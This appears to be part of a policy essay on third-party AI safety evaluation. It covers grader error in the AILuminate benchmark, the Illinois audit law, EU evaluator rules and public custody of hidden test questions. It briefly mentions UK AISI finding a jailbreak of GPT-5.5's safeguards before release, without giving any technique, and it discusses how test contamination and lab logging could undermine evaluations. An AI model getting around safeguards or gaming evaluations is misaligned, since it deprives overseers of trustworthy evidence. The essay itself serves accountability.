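Comparing with a reference keeps the grades meaningful as the test changes, but it doesn't cancel the grader's mistakes. Suppose that the reference violates the standard in 3 per cent of answers and a new model in 1 per cent. The new model has a third of the reference's rate and deserves "very good". If the grader catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable answers, it will report:

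- Reference: 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 4.6 per cent
- New model: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9 per cent

The ratio is now 0.62, so the model gets only "good". False alarms move every model's result closer to the reference's, which makes safe models look worse and unsafe ones look better. The top grade is even more sensitive to false alarms because it requires fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 answers. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of acceptable answers would report about 120 violations even if there were none.

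The companies whose models are tested also help to fund the test and write its rules. When MLCommons, the custodian, launched the test, its working group included technical staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, alongside academics and civil society representatives. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, was also an engineer at Google.

Because the members compete with each other, they have good reason to object if the test favours one of them, but much less reason to object to a standard that is easy for all of them. A model can be rated "good" while being no safer than a small open model, and outsiders may reasonably ask whether a body without AI companies would have chosen that bar. MLCommons could partly address this concern by publishing what each company contributes and letting an outside reader check a random sample of the hidden prompts.

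AILuminate also covers only a small part of a safety audit. Each prompt in the first version was a single request, so the test couldn't detect a model that complied after ten minutes of persuasion. It measures whether a model refuses requests, not the capabilities it would show if it complied. And unless the model runs in an enclave, as in the Google pilot that used MLCommons' questions, the test exposes the hidden prompts to the lab's computers.

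MLCommons has since begun work on a standard for AI agents. Contributors include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, universities, testing companies and France's national measurement laboratory. The first version covers agents that take limited actions, such as placing an order or issuing a refund. Testing these actions is useful to a business choosing a product, but they are very different from the hacking and research tasks that worry safety evaluators most.

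### What evaluators have agreed on

An audit law can refer to accepted professional practice, if it exists. In June 2026, a project called Evals-Consensus published guidance based on a Delphi survey and a public consultation, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). In a Delphi survey, experts rate a list of proposals separately, see a summary of the others' ratings, and then rate the proposals again. They can change their minds without having to defer to the most forceful speaker in a meeting.

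The organisers registered their method in advance and sought out people from government, universities, industry and evaluation groups, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Registration makes it harder to drop an inconvenient question later. The resulting guidance recommends that evaluators adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. People and organisations from several sectors signed a statement in support.

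Such a survey can show that a practice is widely acceptable, but not that it works. It also favours requirements that participants can easily meet. Most evaluators can agree to report a model's settings, but a rule that outsiders must be able to verify whether a model or a test is ready for use would be harder to agree on, because some participants work for the organisations that would have to give outsiders access.

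The evaluators' standard AEF-1 is another source of agreed practice. The groups behind it include METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs and AVERI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU, has endorsed key provisions of the standard. That gives it some official weight, but evaluators still decide whether to follow it.

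*Between Rigor and Reality* found no established norms for when to revise, supplement or withdraw a safety benchmark. A custodian of public tests would need a rule for this from the start, such as replacing a question after a set number of uses or whenever someone finds it online.

### Illinois: auditing a lab against its own plan

Interest in compulsory audits is growing quickly. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people.

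Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), they must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but don't require an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

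The independence rules deal mainly with money. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An evaluator would presumably fail this test if a lab owned shares in it. It is less clear whether free tokens for an evaluator's own research or donations from a lab's employees would count as a financial interest.

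Illinois also requires the auditor to be competent and to screen for conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

The scope of the audit matters at least as much. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower audit, of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which are the documents in which a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them.

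On either description, the audit mainly checks whether the lab kept its promises. Suppose a lab's framework commits it to run its own hacking test before each release and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60 per cent. An auditor could confirm that the lab ran the test, that the model scored 45 per cent and that the staff recorded the score correctly. The lab would then pass on the basis of its own test, pass mark and score, even if it ran the test in a weak harness with a small token budget.

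A good auditor could go further. The law gives auditors access to reasonably necessary material, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written while the law was still a bill. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If those practices required auditors to rerun a sample of tests in an independent harness, the auditor in the example might discover that the model could score 70 per cent.

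AI safety has no generally accepted auditing standards yet. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. This criticism is fair as of summer 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. By then, AEF-1, the consensus guidance and the accounting rule for client data could together supply most of a standard. If nobody adopts them, auditors will probably choose their own methods, and labs will be free to pick the least demanding.

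A smaller provision that could help public archives requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the summaries include the harness, the token budget and the number of runs, outsiders could track how a lab's setup changes from one model to the next.

### Europe: outside evaluators and a regulator's own tests

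Labs that make general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose risks to society as a whole, in addition to testing the models themselves. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the lab for money, operations or management and can reach its own conclusions.

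Under the Code, a lab needs no outside evaluator if its new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and openly for an evaluator but found nobody qualified. In both cases the lab supplies all the evidence. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that the shortage reduces labs' obligations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence to expect from evaluators.

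The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. In March 2026 it published draft rules for these evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomes most of them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft spells out that this includes:

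- the model's weights
- the computers that host it, and the state of the running system
- every level of access that the lab gives its own employees

With that access, the Commission could check which version it was testing and run it in a harness of its choice. It could also order a lab to switch off any logging that might track the evaluation, and under the draft the lab would have to comply. Evaluators have wanted such guarantees for years. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentioned guarantees against logging as a way to protect tests, but UK AISI had to negotiate for them.

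Uuk's main complaint is about the draft's criteria for experts. They cover whether an expert has shared owners, managers, staff, resources or contracts with a lab in the past 12 months. They leave out research funding, computing arrangements and seats on advisory boards, and the draft doesn't require experts to declare their interests. The Commission only has to take the criteria into account. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the drug industry within the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years.

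Uuk doesn't want to copy those rules immediately, because so many of the people who can test these models have worked at a lab. He proposes waiving restrictions on past ties until August 2028 while banning current ties. Experts would also have to wait 12 months before joining a lab. This is a reasonable compromise, since recent experience at a lab is useful to an evaluator.

The draft has two other gaps that could make the tests less convincing. Uuk asks the Commission to make clear that it can test the model without its safeguards as well as the released version. He also notes that the draft doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, so the public might have to trust the regulator as blindly as it now trusts the labs.

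| Rule | Who checks the lab | Who chooses the checker | Could the lab supply the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | An auditor, every year | The lab | Yes, where its own framework relies on its own tests |
| California and New York | Nobody has to | The lab, if it uses anyone | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators, besides the lab | The lab | Yes, when an exception applies |
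| Commission evaluations, under the March 2026 draft | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | It could, but the Commission would have enough access to run its own |

Broad access doesn't guarantee a useful result, since even an expert with a model's weights will learn little from a poor test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point, in its title, about the access that leading labs have promised to outside evaluators.

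### GPT-5.5: good public tools without the power to finish

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that got past the model's safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said outside testers it had brought in confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not properly verify the final version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. He accepts that the new safeguards may work and that OpenAI has other protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, but he objects that no lab has to wait for a government's tests or act on them.

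The missing check would not have taken long. Suppose the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak varies randomly, with an average of six hours. If the final version were as weak as the first, the probability that a search of *t* hours finds none would be e^(−*t*/6), or about 2 per cent after 24 hours. But a single success gives only a rough estimate of the average. If the true average were 18 hours, the institute would need 54 hours of searching, just under seven working days for one person, to reduce the chance of failure to 5 per cent.

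So the episode counts against voluntary access much more than against public testing. A rule requiring labs to give the tester the final version at least two weeks before release would have fixed this problem. It would also have delayed any last-minute improvements to the safeguards, so the rule should let a lab strengthen them during the two weeks as long as the tester gets the new version too.

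### Objections to public testing

Governments can have their own reasons to want a particular result. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. An organisation with that task may find it awkward to report that an American model is dangerous. Transformer reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was in line to direct CAISI until the Commerce Department changed its mind. The episode shows how easily politicians can change who is in charge, though it doesn't show that anyone influenced a test.

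A public testing body also competes with hospitals and schools for money. A government that wants to attract AI companies can weaken it by keeping its budget flat while models become more expensive to test. Like private evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI depend on the labs for access.

The best protection is to avoid relying on one government. A separate organisation could hold the test questions, with funding fixed for several years, perhaps from a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. Institutes in different countries could then run the same hidden questions and publish separately. If the US and UK results differed by more than chance allows, outsiders would know that something was wrong. The international network already has the members to do this, but they would need legal access to the models to run the tests against a lab's wishes.

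A publicly owned test doesn't have to be published. If it were, developers might all train their models to do well on it, as has happened with many public benchmarks. AI Evaluation Digest describes a game-theoretic paper which argues that private tests with randomly chosen content push developers to improve their models broadly, because developers can't tell which skills will be tested.

A custodian could do this with a large pool of questions. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 and the custodian draws 500 at random for each audit. After ten audits, a lab's computers will have processed about 40 per cent of the pool (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The next draw will contain about 200 questions that the lab could have kept and 300 that are new to it. If the model does better on the first group, the custodian has evidence of contamination. With scores near 50 per cent, the custodian would detect a gap of 13 points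 about four times out of five. The custodian would still have to add new questions each year, as well as new kinds of task.

Dangerous content in a test is as much a reason for public ownership as a reason against it. Governments already have secure rooms, cleared staff and laws against leaks, which most private evaluators lack. They can let a few outside experts check the questions and follow Canada's advice to publish everything else about the test. However, governments tend to classify too much. They may be right to classify a report that a model can help build a weapon, but they should publish the grader's error rate.

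The objection that public bodies lag behind the models is partly right. The international network took 20 months to publish its first best-practice document, which left out agents working on long tasks even though labs were already selling them. But UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 showed that a public body can test quickly, and Epoch AI, a private owner, was slow to correct FrontierMath.

The tests will fall behind if a small staff tries to cover everything. According to AISI, France's evaluation institute suggests first deciding which decision a test should inform and what result would change it, then starting with quick tests and going deeper only if they find something. A public custodian could apply this by keeping a small number of hidden tests for the abilities that laws and safety frameworks refer to, and leaving experimental tests to private evaluators until those tests prove useful. Labs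 could help by reporting new kinds of misuse they see in their logs. The custodian could draw on these reports to write new questions, without giving the labs a say in which questions it used.
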